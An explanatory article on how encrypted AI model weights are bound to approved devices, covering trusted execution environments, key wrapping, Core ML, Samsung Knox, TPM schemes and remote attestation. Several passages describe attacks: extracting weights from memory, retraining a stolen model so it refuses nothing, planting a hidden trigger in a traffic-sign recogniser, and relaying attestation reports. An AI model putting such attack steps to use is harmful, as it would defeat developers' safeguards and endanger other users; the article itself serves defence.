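# How encrypted AI models are matched to the devices that run them

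## What is an encrypted model, and whom is the encryption meant to keep out?

An encrypted AI model is one whose developer has scrambled its weights with a secret key, so that a copy of the file is useless without that key. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them in readable form can run and alter the model. Developers encrypt weights when a model has to run on hardware that somebody else controls, such as a customer's phone, a factory camera or a server in a bank's data centre. The device must still be able to use the weights, and most of the subject follows from that requirement.

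### What the file holds

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Deep Learning*, give the step at its core: each artificial neuron takes the outputs $a_1,\dots,a_n$ of earlier neurons, multiplies each by a weight, and adds a constant called a bias,

$$w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_na_n + b.$$

Training sets the values of $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and $b$. A model file has to record these numbers and the computation graph, the plan of which operations run, in what order, and on which earlier results. *SoK*, a survey of AI on mobile devices (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model files inside phone apps also hold the expected shapes of inputs and outputs, and extras such as lists of labels or tokenizers (the tables that cut text into units). These files are easy to find because their names end in .tflite, .mlmodel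 or .pte, depending on the software that runs them.

Developers often distribute large language models in a format called Safetensors. A Safetensors file starts with a short readable header that lists the name, shape and position of every tensor (an array of numbers, typically one weight matrix), and the numbers themselves follow. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has 707 tensors. Protection schemes generally start with the weights, because these are expensive to train and contain traces of any private data used in training. A developer with an unusual architecture may also want to hide the computation graph.

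### Why the weights leave home

A developer can avoid the problem by running the model only in its own data centre. Phone apps often run the model on the phone instead because, as Huang and colleagues explain, this keeps sensitive data on the phone, avoids the delay of contacting a server, and works without a connection. The same reasons apply more strongly to the drones, glucose sensors and power-grid equipment that Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, discuss in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*. A drone, for example, cannot wait for a distant server to identify what is in front of it.

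Customers are driving the move to run the largest models on their own machines. In *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, Google's Shirodkar (2025) described organisations that must keep their data on their own premises because of regulation, sovereignty rules, latency or the volume of data. They had made do with open-source models until Google offered its Gemini models on local machines, including air-gapped ones, which have no link to any outside network. Amazon and Anthropic followed with Claude in December 2026. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the customer supplies the building, power and network connection, while Amazon installs and operates the system. "The customer's own machines" can therefore mean a server that the customer administers or a sealed system that it only houses, and the customer's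 chances of reaching the weights differ greatly between the two.

A developer whose weights leak can lose control of the model as well as sales. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, every request passes through the developer, who can refuse it, log it, close the account behind it or retire the model. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything, and the developer can't update or withdraw that copy. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, makes the commercial point that once the weights have left, the builder has no technical means of enforcing the contract. Oesch and colleagues observe that revocation can cut a device off from future keys and updates but cannot recall weights that somebody has already extracted.

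Stealing a model can also harm its other users. An attacker who has the weights can work out which small changes to an image will make the model misclassify it, then try the altered image on any other device that runs the model. Huang and colleagues describe another possible attack, on a traffic-sign recogniser, in which the attacker extracts the model, plants a hidden trigger in it, puts it back into the app, and later activates the trigger by placing a pattern on a real sign.

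### What encryption does, and where it stops

Symmetric encryption uses one secret key both to scramble data and to restore it. It is fast and protects the bulk of a model file, usually with the AES cipher. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt, so two parties who have never met can exchange a secret. It is much slower than symmetric encryption, so engineers use it for short items, mainly to send symmetric keys. Digital signatures rely on related mathematics. The holder of the private key signs a text, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

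With some ciphers, an attacker who cannot read an encrypted file can still change the decrypted weights by flipping bits in the file. Authenticated encryption detects such changes by using a short tag computed from the key and the data. If even one bit has changed, the tag no longer matches and the software rejects the file.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines these parts in an encrypted version of Safetensors. It gives each tensor its own random key, encrypts the tensor with an authenticated form of AES, and stores the authentication tag in the header. It then encrypts each tensor's key under a master key. The encrypted key, called a wrapped key, can be stored openly in the file. The header stays readable so that ordinary tools can still navigate the file, but it carries a signature against tampering. These additions take up about a quarter of a kilobyte per tensor,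 or 178 kilobytes for Qwen3-32B. Loading one tensor of about 300 megabytes took 0.41 seconds. Decryption accounted for 0.055 seconds of that, and copying data in memory accounted for most of the rest.

The encryption protects the model against a narrow threat. Zhu and colleagues assume an adversary who has the entire file but none of the keys. When a legitimate user loads the model, the software decrypts each tensor at first use and keeps the readable plaintext in ordinary memory from then on.

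Security engineers distinguish between data at rest (on a disk), in transit (on a network) and in use (in memory, during computation). Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, notes that encryption has for years covered customers' prompts at rest and in transit, but does not protect them while a model processes them. On an ordinary server, the model's weights are also in plaintext while in use, both in memory and on the links between chips, where, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the operating system or a person with physical access can read them.

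### The owner as adversary

In textbook encryption, a sender and a receiver trust each other and want to keep out an eavesdropper. A developer who ships a model may have to protect it from the receiver. Film studios have faced the same difficulty for decades, since players must show a film to customers without letting them copy it.

*Amulet* (2025), a research design for protecting models on devices, treats the device's user as the adversary. It assumes that the user controls the operating system, the graphics processor and the external memory, and can query the model without limit. Much commercial work on protecting computation has instead tried to protect customers' data from providers. Amazon, for instance, advertises its on-premises Claude service with the guarantee that neither Amazon nor Anthropic can see the customer's data. By contrast, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, the company behind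 the standard that Pogorelec describes, says the standard "protects the model from the customer."

Most hospitals and banks have no wish to steal a model, but a design still has to resist a server's own administrator, because an intruder who takes over the server can do whatever the administrator can. Assuming that the attacker controls the device is even more reasonable on phones, since anyone can install an app on their own phone and watch it run. Huang and colleagues therefore rate attacks on shipped model files as more practical than attacks that require control over another person's inputs.

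### One chip, two worlds

If the owner controls the operating system, the weights must be kept where the operating system cannot read them. They can be kept in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates its code and data from the rest of the device. Everything outside the TEE is called the normal world.

Arm TrustZone, which most phones contain, is the simplest example. VanNostrand and colleagues describe how it runs two environments, the Secure world and the Normal world, on the same processor core and divides memory and peripherals between them. The phone's operating system runs in the Normal world, and the hardware blocks it from accessing the memory and peripherals assigned to the Secure world. A small separate kernel runs the trusted applications in the Secure world.

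Suppose an app identifies plants from photographs, and its model's encrypted weights are in the phone's ordinary storage. The app copies the encrypted weights and the photograph into memory that both the Normal world and the Secure world can reach. A trusted application in the Secure world moves the weights into its own memory, decrypts them, runs the model on the photograph and passes back the word "foxglove". The Normal world has handled the encrypted file, the photograph and the answer, but never the readable weights. VanNostrand and colleagues judge designs strictly, assuming that the user has the weights if they are ever unencrypted where the Normal world can reach them.

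How much protection this separation gives depends on the chip. The Raspberry Pi 3, a popular small board, supports some TrustZone operations but lacks the component that divides memory between the secure and normal worlds, and it has no hardware for storing keys securely. Developers can therefore use it to test a TrustZone design, but not to protect a model.

### Who might attack

The weakest attacker has only files copied from a device or a download server. A stronger attacker, who may be the device's owner or an intruder, has full control of the software in the normal world. The strongest can physically examine the device in a laboratory.

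| Attacker | What they can reach | Does encrypting the stored file stop them? | Does a TEE stop them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File copier | The model file | Yes, while the key stays secret | The file's encryption already does |
| Software controller | Everything in the normal world, including its memory while the model runs | No, if decryption happens in the normal world | Yes, if readable weights never leave the TEE and the TEE has no exploitable flaw |
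| Laboratory attacker | The chip, its memory and its electrical signals | No | It depends on the chip |

Within the middle row, researchers make different assumptions about how active the attacker is, and a scheme that withstands a passive owner may fail against an active one. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) assumes an owner who runs the software as intended but records everything it exposes. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a TrustZone design for language models, assumes a more active attacker, who can use peripherals to read memory directly or make the operating system return false answers to requests from the TEE.

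The bottom row covers a wide range of attackers. Oesch and colleagues separate an attacker who has captured a device, and can read its storage and measure its power use or radio emissions, from one who can open the chip package and place probes on the circuit. They also warn against treating such a list as a strict ranking. Some attacks that disturb a processor's voltage or clock to make it miscalculate need only software, while having a phone does not by itself give an attacker access to its TEE. They want any security claim to specify how many queries, measurements and captured devices the attacker has, and how much time and equipment.

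Designers often don't try to defend against physical attacks. *TZ-LLM* excludes physical attacks on memory because TrustZone does not require memory to be encrypted. Server hardware offers more protection, though accounts differ on how much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes weights that stay encrypted in the graphics processor's memory as well as on the links. *CloakLM* (2026) maintains that someone with hardware probes, or a way around the firmware, can still recover plaintext weights from that memory with the protection switched on. The difference may hardly matter for a server in a locked room, but it matters a good deal if the suspected attacker has access to the room.

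### What an attacker might get

Oesch and colleagues distinguish three outcomes that "stealing the model" can mean. An attacker may copy the protected file and get it to run elsewhere. An attacker may recover usable weights, and then run them on any machine or alter them in any way. An attacker may also keep querying the model on its intended device.

A scheme can prevent one kind of attack and leave others open. One published design, HPNN, trains a network to work properly only with a secret key inside the device, so a copied file is worthless on other hardware. Oesch and colleagues report that later researchers recovered information about the key from the locked weights, the architecture and the model's output scores, without reading the key itself.

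Encryption can do least to prevent querying, because the customer has paid for a model that answers queries. With enough answers, an attacker may be able to train a surrogate model, a copy that performs about as well as the original. This is called black-box extraction when the attacker uses only the answers. Attackers can often start from a public model, because many commercial models are public ones that a developer has refined on private data. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* therefore assumes that the attacker has the public original, the disguised weights that the device exposes, and up to 1% of the task data.

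### Pairing and protection in use

Keeping usable weights from the owner requires two separate measures, pairing and protection in use. Pairing makes the model key, the secret that decrypts one model's weights, available only on the intended device. A developer can store the key in the device, release it only after receiving proof of what the device is and what software it runs (attestation), or derive it from physical irregularities in the chip. Protection in use hides the weights from the normal world during computation.

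Pairing a model with a device and protecting it while it runs are separate safeguards, and either can fail while the other succeeds. CryptoTensors files support pairing by carrying conditions that a device must meet before a server releases the master key. But if the approved machine then decrypts the weights into ordinary memory, its administrator can copy them, and researchers have taken decrypted models from the memory of running phone apps. Conversely, a trusted execution environment (TEE) may be sound, but a developer who cannot tell it from a program that imitates it may send the key to the imitation, where the hardware doesn't protect the model. For proprietary models on customers' servers, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* requires both safeguards against the machine's operator, who must have no access to the model keys or to the decrypted memory while the model runs.

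## How does a device obtain the key that opens the model?

A developer can send an encrypted model file over any channel, but the key needs a safer one, which an encrypted file format does not provide. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, assume that CryptoTensors users already have a trustworthy key server and leave key distribution out of their design. A developer can hide the key in the app, have the device fetch it from a server and store it, or keep it in security hardware that uses the key without revealing it. These options differ in who can access the key and in how many models one leaked key would open.

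### Hiding the key in the app

OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, has no encryption of its own, so its documentation shows how developers can add it. The developer encrypts the model with a separate tool, and the app decrypts it into a temporary block of memory and passes that block to OpenVINO. In the sample code, the user supplies the password. Asking for a password works for a company protecting its own model on its own machines. A developer who wants to keep the weights from the user can't do this, and the easiest alternative is to write the key into the program.

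If the key is stored in the app, every customer receives the same key. Someone who finds it in one copy, perhaps by pausing the program just as it starts to decrypt, can open the model in every copy. The developer can release a new version with a new key, but an attacker can search that version too. White-box cryptography tries to make the search harder by merging the key into large lookup tables, so that the program can decrypt without the key appearing in memory. *On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption* (Bang and Lee, 2025) suggests adding white-box cryptography to a hardware scheme, but acknowledges its known weaknesses against algebraic, side-channel and invasive attacks. An attacker may not have to recover the key, since anyone who copies the tables out of the app can use them to decrypt the model.

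### Fetching the key from a server

If the key is not in the app, someone with only the app's files has nothing to decrypt the model with. The server can also check a request before sending the key. Once the key arrives, its safety depends on how the device stores and uses it.

One developer described such a scheme in June 2026 on Apple's developer forum, under the title *MLModelAsset(specification:blobMapping:) with mlprogram model*. The app downloads an encrypted model, gets the key from the developer's server and keeps it in the keychain, Apple's protected store for small secrets. Storing the key caused no trouble. However, when the app loaded the decrypted model entirely from memory, every prediction was correct but much slower than usual. Predictions were fast when the app instead wrote the decrypted model to a temporary folder, compiled it there and deleted the files afterwards, but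 this briefly left a readable copy of the model on disk.

Apple offers a ready-made alternative in Core ML, its framework for running models inside apps. Katti and Durant (2020) demonstrated this alternative when Apple introduced it, in *Use model deployment and security with Core ML*. The developer opens the model in Xcode, Apple's programming tool, requests an encryption key, and chooses the team account that will build the app. Apple's server generates the key, stores it and returns a copy, which Xcode saves in a .mlmodelkey file. The developer then adds an encryption flag and the file's location to the project's settings (Apple, *Encrypting a Model in Your App*). Xcode then compiles and encrypts the model each time it builds the app. Customers get the encrypted model inside the app or as a separate download.

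On the customer's phone, the app loads the encrypted model with much the same call it would use for an unencrypted one. The first time, the operating system fetches the key from Apple, stores it and decrypts the model. Later loads use the stored key and need no network connection. The decrypted model exists only in memory, and the file on disk stays encrypted.

In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, Pastuszak (2026) examined the system from outside and found that it encrypts models with AES-128, and that the phone's request for a key includes a key identifier, the model's name and the developer's team identifier. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles key delivery and decryption in code that Apple has deliberately made hard to follow. Pastuszak did not extract a key, but he got another company's app to run its encrypted model on inputs he chose.

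A Core ML key belongs to a model and a development team, not to one phone, because every copy of the app contains the same encrypted file. The copy of the key that Apple returns to the developer is therefore as sensitive as any key on a phone. Katti and Durant advise keeping it in the team's secure key store so that colleagues can build the app too. Pastuszak worked out how Apple lays out the encrypted file and concluded that he lacked only the original key. If a developer accidentally published the .mlmodelkey file with the app's source code, anyone who had downloaded the app could probably decrypt the model without attacking a phone.

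Depending on Apple's server also makes an app less reliable. The phone fetches the key when the app loads the model, not when the user installs the app. An answer in the forum thread *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access* therefore advises developers to load the model as soon as the user first opens the app, when a connection is more likely. In July 2025, the server failed for some developers. One reported in *ML models failed to decrypt and load* that a released app had suddenly stopped getting its key, with an error stating that no record of the key existed. A second team reported the same failure for all its users and found it gone the next day. Generating a new key would have helped customers only after they updated the app. If the second team meant literally all its users, the failure also affected phones that should already have stored the key, which does not fit Apple's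 description of a single fetch.

Other developers have reported problems on particular devices. In *Encrypted CoreML model load failed with error*, a developer of image effects reported that models occasionally failed to decrypt until the user restarted the phone or reinstalled the app. The developer could reproduce the fault by launching and force-closing the app a few hundred times. In *Core ML model decryption on Intel chips* (2025), another developer reported that an encrypted model loaded on Macs with Apple chips but not on a 2019 Intel MacBook Air, although the unencrypted version loaded there.

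Core ML's encryption may not cover the newest kinds of model either. Apple now has a second framework, Core AI, which an engineer recommended for generative models in a 2026 answer to the forum question *Core ML RIP?*. The engineer also confirmed that Core ML is still supported. The index of Apple's *Core AI* documentation lists no articles on model encryption, whereas the *Core ML* index lists two. Core AI may still be able to load encrypted models, but developers should check before relying on it to protect a language model.

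### One large file, many small keys

A developer could give each device its own encrypted copy of the model, but the copies soon take up a lot of space. Suppose the model is 8 gigabytes and a million devices need it. Encrypting it separately for each device produces

$$10^6 \times 8\ \text{GB} = 8\ \text{petabytes}$$

of files. With wrapping, the developer encrypts the model once under a random model key, then encrypts only that key for each device. If a wrapped key takes up 100 bytes, the total is

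$$8\ \text{GB} + 10^6 \times 100\ \text{bytes} = 8\ \text{GB} + 100\ \text{MB}.$$

Wrapping reduces storage and preparation, and it lets app stores and download networks serve one identical file to everybody, though every device still has to download its 8 gigabytes. If encryption runs as fast as the decryption that Zhu and colleagues measured, encrypting 8 gigabytes takes about 1.5 seconds. Without wrapping, a million separate encryptions would take a machine like theirs 17 days, and the developer would have to repeat them for each new version of the model.

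Naskar (2026), in *Tessera*, a design for a chip that nobody has yet manufactured, wraps keys in a particularly direct way. The manufacturer gives each device a pair of RSA keys, RSA being a widely used form of public-key encryption. The private key goes into fuses on the chip, a kind of memory that can be written only once, and only a protected part of the chip called the secure enclave can read it. The public key goes into a certificate. To authorise a device, the developer computes

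$$B = \text{RSA-OAEP}(pk_{\text{dev}},\; k \,\|\, H).$$

Here $pk_{\text{dev}}$ is the device's public key, $k$ is the 256-bit model key, and $H$ is a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the developer's app-signing certificate. The symbol $\|$ means the two values are joined end to end. OAEP is a padding method that adds randomness and makes decryption fail if anyone has altered the encrypted result.

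The untrusted operating system passes $B$ to the enclave, which decrypts it with the private key and compares $H$ with the signature of the app requesting the model. If they match, the enclave loads $k$ directly into the circuit that decrypts weights on their way to the AI accelerator. The main processor never handles $k$. $H$ identifies only the signing certificate, so any app signed with the same certificate would pass the check.

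With a 2048-bit RSA key, $B$ is always 256 bytes long, so a million devices would need 256 megabytes of wrapped keys. Elliptic-curve encryption, a newer public-key method, brings the length of $B$ closer to 100 bytes. Either size is negligible beside the model. Sharing one encrypted file across devices is harder with Tessera because its circuit decrypts each 64-byte piece of the model using a value computed from the piece's physical address in memory. A file that the developer encrypts once will therefore decrypt properly only on devices that load it at the same addresses, unless each device re-encrypts it on arrival.

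### Samsung's chain of keys

Samsung sold phones with a more elaborate system, Knox ML Model Protection. The company introduced it in 2021 and discontinued it with Android 15, according to the Samsung Knox end-of-support notice. The surviving Samsung Knox documentation describes the full chain of keys, which begins on the developer's computer.

1. The developer gives Samsung's encryption tool a model and a policy file. The policy lists the apps that may use the model, each by its package name, its developer's signing key and the lowest acceptable version number.
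2. The tool generates a random Model Root Key and a random value called a salt. It derives two further keys from them with HMAC-SHA256, a hash function that takes a secret key:

$$K_{\text{dec}} = \text{HMAC}(K_{\text{root}};\ \text{salt},\ c_1), \qquad K_{\text{val}} = \text{HMAC}(K_{\text{root}};\ \text{salt},\ c_2).$$

3. The tool encrypts the weights with the Model Decryption Key, $K_{\text{dec}}$, using AES-GCM, an authenticated form of AES. It splits a large model into blocks so that the phone can decrypt several at once. The authentication of each block covers its position, so an attacker can't rearrange the blocks without detection.
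4. With the Model Validation Key, $K_{\text{val}}$, the tool computes an authentication code over the policy, the model's identifier and its version number.
5. Finally, it encrypts the Model Root Key with the public half of a Model Origin Key and places the result in the package.

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are different fixed strings, so someone who learns $K_{\text{dec}}$ cannot work out $K_{\text{val}}$ from it. An attacker who has a model's decryption key therefore can't add an app to the policy and produce a matching authentication code.

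The phone has to obtain the private half of the origin key once, before it can open any package. After an attestation check on the phone, Samsung's server sends this private key to a small trusted program in TrustZone. The server encrypts it for transit under a key derived from the phone's own Device Root Key, so an intercepted copy would be useless on another phone.

When an app later loads a model, a system component, the Knox ML Service, checks the app against the policy and requests the key from the trusted program. The trusted program decrypts the Model Root Key, derives the validation key and checks the authentication code. According to Samsung Knox's *Encrypt and execute model*, it then derives the decryption key and returns it to the Knox ML Service, which decrypts the model and passes it to the processor or accelerator that will run it. The origin key stays inside TrustZone, but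 the individual model's key and weights leave it. Samsung warns that model data can remain in a graphics processor's unused memory for some time after the app has finished.

### Did Samsung's phones share an origin key?

Phones that could open the same package almost certainly shared the private half of the origin key, though Samsung does not state this outright. The public half came with the encryption tool. A developer made a package once, without knowing which phones would open it, and could put it on a public server for any supported phone to download. Only the matching private key can decrypt the root key, so each of those phones needed the same one.

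One document, Samsung Knox's *Knox SDK for Model Protection deployment*, suggests instead that each device has a different key, because it calls the key that a phone obtains from the server a "Device Encryption Key". But the name may only mean that the key is kept on the device, or it may refer to the per-device encryption used during delivery. Devices with different private keys could not all decrypt a root key that the developer had encrypted once under one public key.

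Samsung may have used several origin keys, since each package contained a reference to the one it needed and the setup procedure delivered "all necessary Model Origin Keys" to the phone. Different years or product lines could have had different keys. The documentation does not give the number of keys, so nobody outside the company can tell how many phones and packages depended on each one.

If the private origin key leaked, anyone who had it could decrypt the root key in every package made for that origin key, whichever developer made the package. The salt would not stop them, because the phone needs it too, so it has to come with the package. They could derive the decryption keys on an ordinary computer, where no Knox ML Service would enforce the list of allowed apps. Samsung could issue a new origin key for future packages, but anyone with the leaked key could still open any old packages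 they had kept.

A leak from the Knox ML Service would do less damage. An intruder who controlled that component on one phone could copy a model's decryption key as the key left TrustZone. The key would open only that model, but it would open every copy because all customers had the same package.

### Keys that stay in the hardware

A developer who sets up the devices before they leave the factory or workshop can install a key in advance. Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, built such a system on the NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras. The developer writes a secret into the chip's fuses, where only the TEE can read it. Their program for the TEE derives an AES key from this secret with a standard formula,

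$$K = \text{CMAC}(K_{\text{fuse}};\ i \,\|\, \text{label} \,\|\, 0 \,\|\, \text{context} \,\|\, \text{length}),$$

and uses it to decrypt the model. CMAC is a keyed function built from AES, $i$ is a counter, and the label and context are text strings that describe what the key is for. Changing a string produces an unrelated key, so the developer can replace $K$ even though the secret in the fuses is permanent. In the prototype both strings are fixed, so all the models prepared for one device would share a key.

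The device never needs a network connection to start the model. Vandenberghe and colleagues chose this arrangement because an earlier TrustZone system, WaTZ, releases secrets only after contact with a trusted server, which rules out equipment that must start offline. In return, the researchers have to assume that no attacker can listen in or interfere while the developer installs the secret.

Because the derived key encrypts the model directly, the developer faces the distribution problem again. Devices with different secrets each need their own encrypted copy of the model. A fleet that shares one secret can use a single file, but a leak affects every device and nobody can rewrite the fuses. The developer could avoid both problems by wrapping, which means encrypting the model once under a random key and using each device's derived key only to encrypt that random key.

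Many laptops and some small boards have a trusted platform module (TPM), which stores keys and carries out operations with them. Software can use a key that the TPM marks as non-exportable, but can't read it out. Bang and Lee used a TPM to tie a model to a single device without moving the model into a TEE. On a Raspberry Pi 4, they encrypted two layers of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, choosing layers whose exposure would reveal the most about what the model does or about its training data. These are usually the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a label, and a layer close to it.

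The developer removes the readable weights of these layers from the model file and stores each layer in a separate encrypted file. When the model loads, the program opens a session with the TPM and meets the conditions attached to the key. For example, the software loaded at startup may have to match a recorded measurement, a cryptographic hash that identifies it. The program then decrypts one layer at a time into a temporary buffer, copies the weights into the model and wipes the buffer. Another device's TPM doesn't have the key, so the layers stay encrypted there.

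The first load took 127 milliseconds, against 100 for the unprotected model, and later inference stayed at 100. The itemised costs do not add up to this increase. Bang and Lee report 31.6 milliseconds for setting up the TPM session, 3.3 for decrypting a layer, and 1.8 for copying its weights and wiping the buffer. For two layers that makes

$$31.6 + 2 \times (3.3 + 1.8) = 41.8\ \text{milliseconds},$$

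while the measured rise was 27. The setup alone takes longer than that. Perhaps some of it overlapped with other work during loading, but Bang and Lee do not explain the difference. Leaving the setup out altogether gives 10.2 milliseconds, which doesn't match either. It is reasonable to conclude that the delay is tens of milliseconds and happens once, but the breakdown can't predict the cost for a larger model.

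Bang and Lee concede that a user with root privileges, meaning full control of the operating system, can read the decrypted layers in memory, but they call this exposure brief. However, inference ran at its normal speed after the first load, which suggests that the program did not decrypt the layers again for each prediction. If so, the decrypted weights stayed in memory for as long as the model was loaded, and wiping the buffer removed only an extra copy.

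Bang and Lee are also unclear about what the TPM does with the key, writing that it "releases or uses" the key. If the TPM decrypts the layers itself, a root user gets the weights but not the key. If it releases the key to the program, a root user can also copy the key and decrypt the files on any computer. The TPM in the experiment was a program running in the board's TrustZone environment, not a separate chip, so it was only as secure as that environment. Bang and Lee assume that nobody can compromise the TPM, and they do not test whether the Pi 4 isolates TrustZone's memory any better than the Pi 3 does.

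Someone who steals the files can read the rest of the network. Developers routinely adapt image classifiers by training a new final layer on top of an existing network, which takes far less data than training from scratch. Bang and Lee do not report trying to rebuild the missing layers this way. Their scheme stops a thief from copying the model to another device and running it as is, but it is unknown how much work it would take to repair the copy.

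### What one leak opens

The designs differ most in what happens when a long-term key gets out.

| Who shares the key | Example | What a leak of that key opens | What the developer has to distribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies of an app | Core ML | The app's model, in every copy | One file, with the key sent to each device |
| A class of devices | Samsung's origin key, if phones shared it | Every model packaged for that class, from every developer | One file per model, after a single key delivery to each device |
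| Nobody: each device has its own, which wraps a shared model key | Tessera | Every model authorised for that device | One file per model, plus a few hundred bytes per device |
| Nobody: each device has its own, which encrypts the weights directly | Bang and Lee's TPM scheme | The protected layers on that device | Separately encrypted layers for each device |

Keys for individual devices look much the safest in such a comparison, but they protect a popular model less than one might expect. Every device ends up with the same weights. A thief who decrypts them on one device has the model, and the keys on all the others no longer matter. Suppose that each of a million devices has a one-in-a-million chance of giving up its weights, independently of the rest. The probability that at least one does so is

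$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 0.63.$$

Per-device keys mainly limit what else a thief gets. Breaking one device exposes only the models authorised for it, and the thief has to start again to get the models on another. The developer can also refuse to wrap the next version's key for a device that has leaked. With a class key, breaking one device exposes models from unrelated developers, including models that the device never ran.

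For an app with one modest model, a key shared by all copies may be good enough. Its leak exposes only that model, which a single compromised phone could expose anyway, and Apple runs the key server. A class key is harder to justify, given the damage it can do, but it is convenient. Samsung's developers did not have to run a server or keep track of their customers' phones, and a phone that had received the origin key could open new packages without contacting the developer. For an expensive model, or a device that runs models from several companies, wrapping the key for each device is worth the extra few hundred bytes. The larger burden is administrative, since somebody has to install a private key in every chip and keep a record of the public ones. That record must be reliable because anyone can generate a pair of RSA keys on a laptop, and a developer who wraps a model key for the wrong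 public key lets whoever holds the matching private key open the model.

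## How can the model's owner check a device before releasing the key?

A developer who sells a model to a bank can check the bank's servers through attestation. Each server's hardware signs a report that identifies the chip and the software loaded on it, and the developer releases the model key only if the report is acceptable. The report is needed because the developer rarely has a record of the servers' public keys, and even a correct public key would not show what software a server runs.

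### The exchange

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has published a common vocabulary for such checks. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three main roles. The attester is the device, which produces evidence about itself. The verifier evaluates that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result, for instance by handing over a key. In one of the document's use cases, a manufacturer wants to hide a model's details from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves". The device attests to the manufacturer's service, which then releases either the model or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device.

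A key broker is a server that checks evidence and releases keys. It often acts as both verifier and relying party. Suppose the bank's server requests a model key from the developer's broker.

1. The broker sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The server's hardware and firmware supply measurements of the software that the server has loaded.
3. The hardware signs the measurements and the nonce with its attestation key, a private key that the server's owner should not be able to read.
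4. The broker checks the signature. It then follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to the chip maker's root certificate, which it already holds.
5. The broker checks that the chip maker has not revoked any of these certificates and that the server has current security updates for its firmware.
6. The broker compares the measurements with a list of approved values, and releases the key or refuses.

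Without the nonce, an attacker could record a good report, replace the software and resend the old report. A signed timestamp would also work, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs lack a trustworthy clock. The nonce proves only that the hardware signed the report after the broker sent the challenge. The measurements may be much older, since a server that started in March can sign its March measurements in June.

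The measurements usually build up in stages. Permanent code in the chip measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and so on. Each stage adds its result to a protected register $R$ by the rule

$$R_{\text{new}} = \text{hash}\big(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{hash}(\text{component})\big).$$

Software can extend the register this way but cannot set it to a chosen value. The server sends the broker the signed register value and a log of the components. The broker repeats the calculation from the log and checks whether the result matches the signed value. If the server's owner edits the log, the results will no longer match.

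Checking a report takes little time. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) measured an extra check, discussed below, at 5.2 milliseconds, or 36% of the time for an ordinary verification on Intel TDX, a technology that protects a whole virtual machine. The ordinary verification must therefore have taken about 14 milliseconds. A similar calculation gives roughly 120 milliseconds for reports from SGX, an older Intel technology, when a remote Microsoft service checked them. Neither figure includes the time the server needs to produce and send the report.

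The verifier and the relying party can also be separate. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the relying party forwards the device's evidence to a verifier it trusts. In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed result that it can show to several relying parties. A server with a graphics processor (GPU) may need to provide two reports. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a verifier that checks a report from Intel TDX together with one from the NVIDIA GPU.

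### A genuine report from the wrong machine

The broker can still send the key to a thief even if a report passes all of these checks. Suppose an intruder at the bank controls two machines. Server A has a TEE and runs the approved software. Server B is an ordinary computer on which the intruder can read everything.

Server B requests the model key from the broker and receives a nonce, which it forwards to server A with a request for a report. A's hardware signs a report containing the nonce and the approved measurements, and B passes it to the broker. The report passes the broker's checks because the signature is genuine, the certificates are valid, the nonce is fresh and the software is on the list. The broker then releases the key over an encrypted connection that ends at B, so the intruder can decrypt the model in B's ordinary memory.

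This is a relay attack. The report was genuine and accurately described server A, but it didn't show that A was the machine talking to the broker. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require a secure link between evidence and the environment it describes, so that nobody can trick a verifier with evidence from a more trustworthy machine.

The usual remedy is to put a temporary public key in the report. The approved software on server A generates a new key pair inside the TEE and keeps the private half there. It then asks the hardware to sign a hash of the nonce $n$ and the public half $pk$ along with the measurements $m$. The broker encrypts, or seals, the model key $k$ to that public key:

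$$\text{report} = \text{Sign}_{\text{attestation key}}\big(m,\ \text{hash}(n \,\|\, pk)\big), \qquad \text{sealed key} = \text{Encrypt}_{pk}(k).$$

Server B can still relay the messages, but it cannot open the sealed key. If it replaces $pk$ with its own public key, the hash in the report will not match that key. If it passes the sealed key on to A, the key goes where the developer intended.

The remedy works only if the approved software generates the key pair itself and accepts no public key from outside. The hardware signs whatever hash the software gives it, so if the software on A accepted outside keys, B could submit its own and get a valid report for it. The intruder could load software that accepts outside keys into A's TEE, but the measurements would then change and the broker would refuse to release the model's key.

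Several designs for model protection follow this pattern. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a scheme for testing a model without exposing its weights, the TEE publishes an attestation that contains a public key, and the model's owner encrypts the model key with that public key. *Amulet* uses attestation to set up a shared key with a user's device, which then decrypts the downloaded model inside its TEE.

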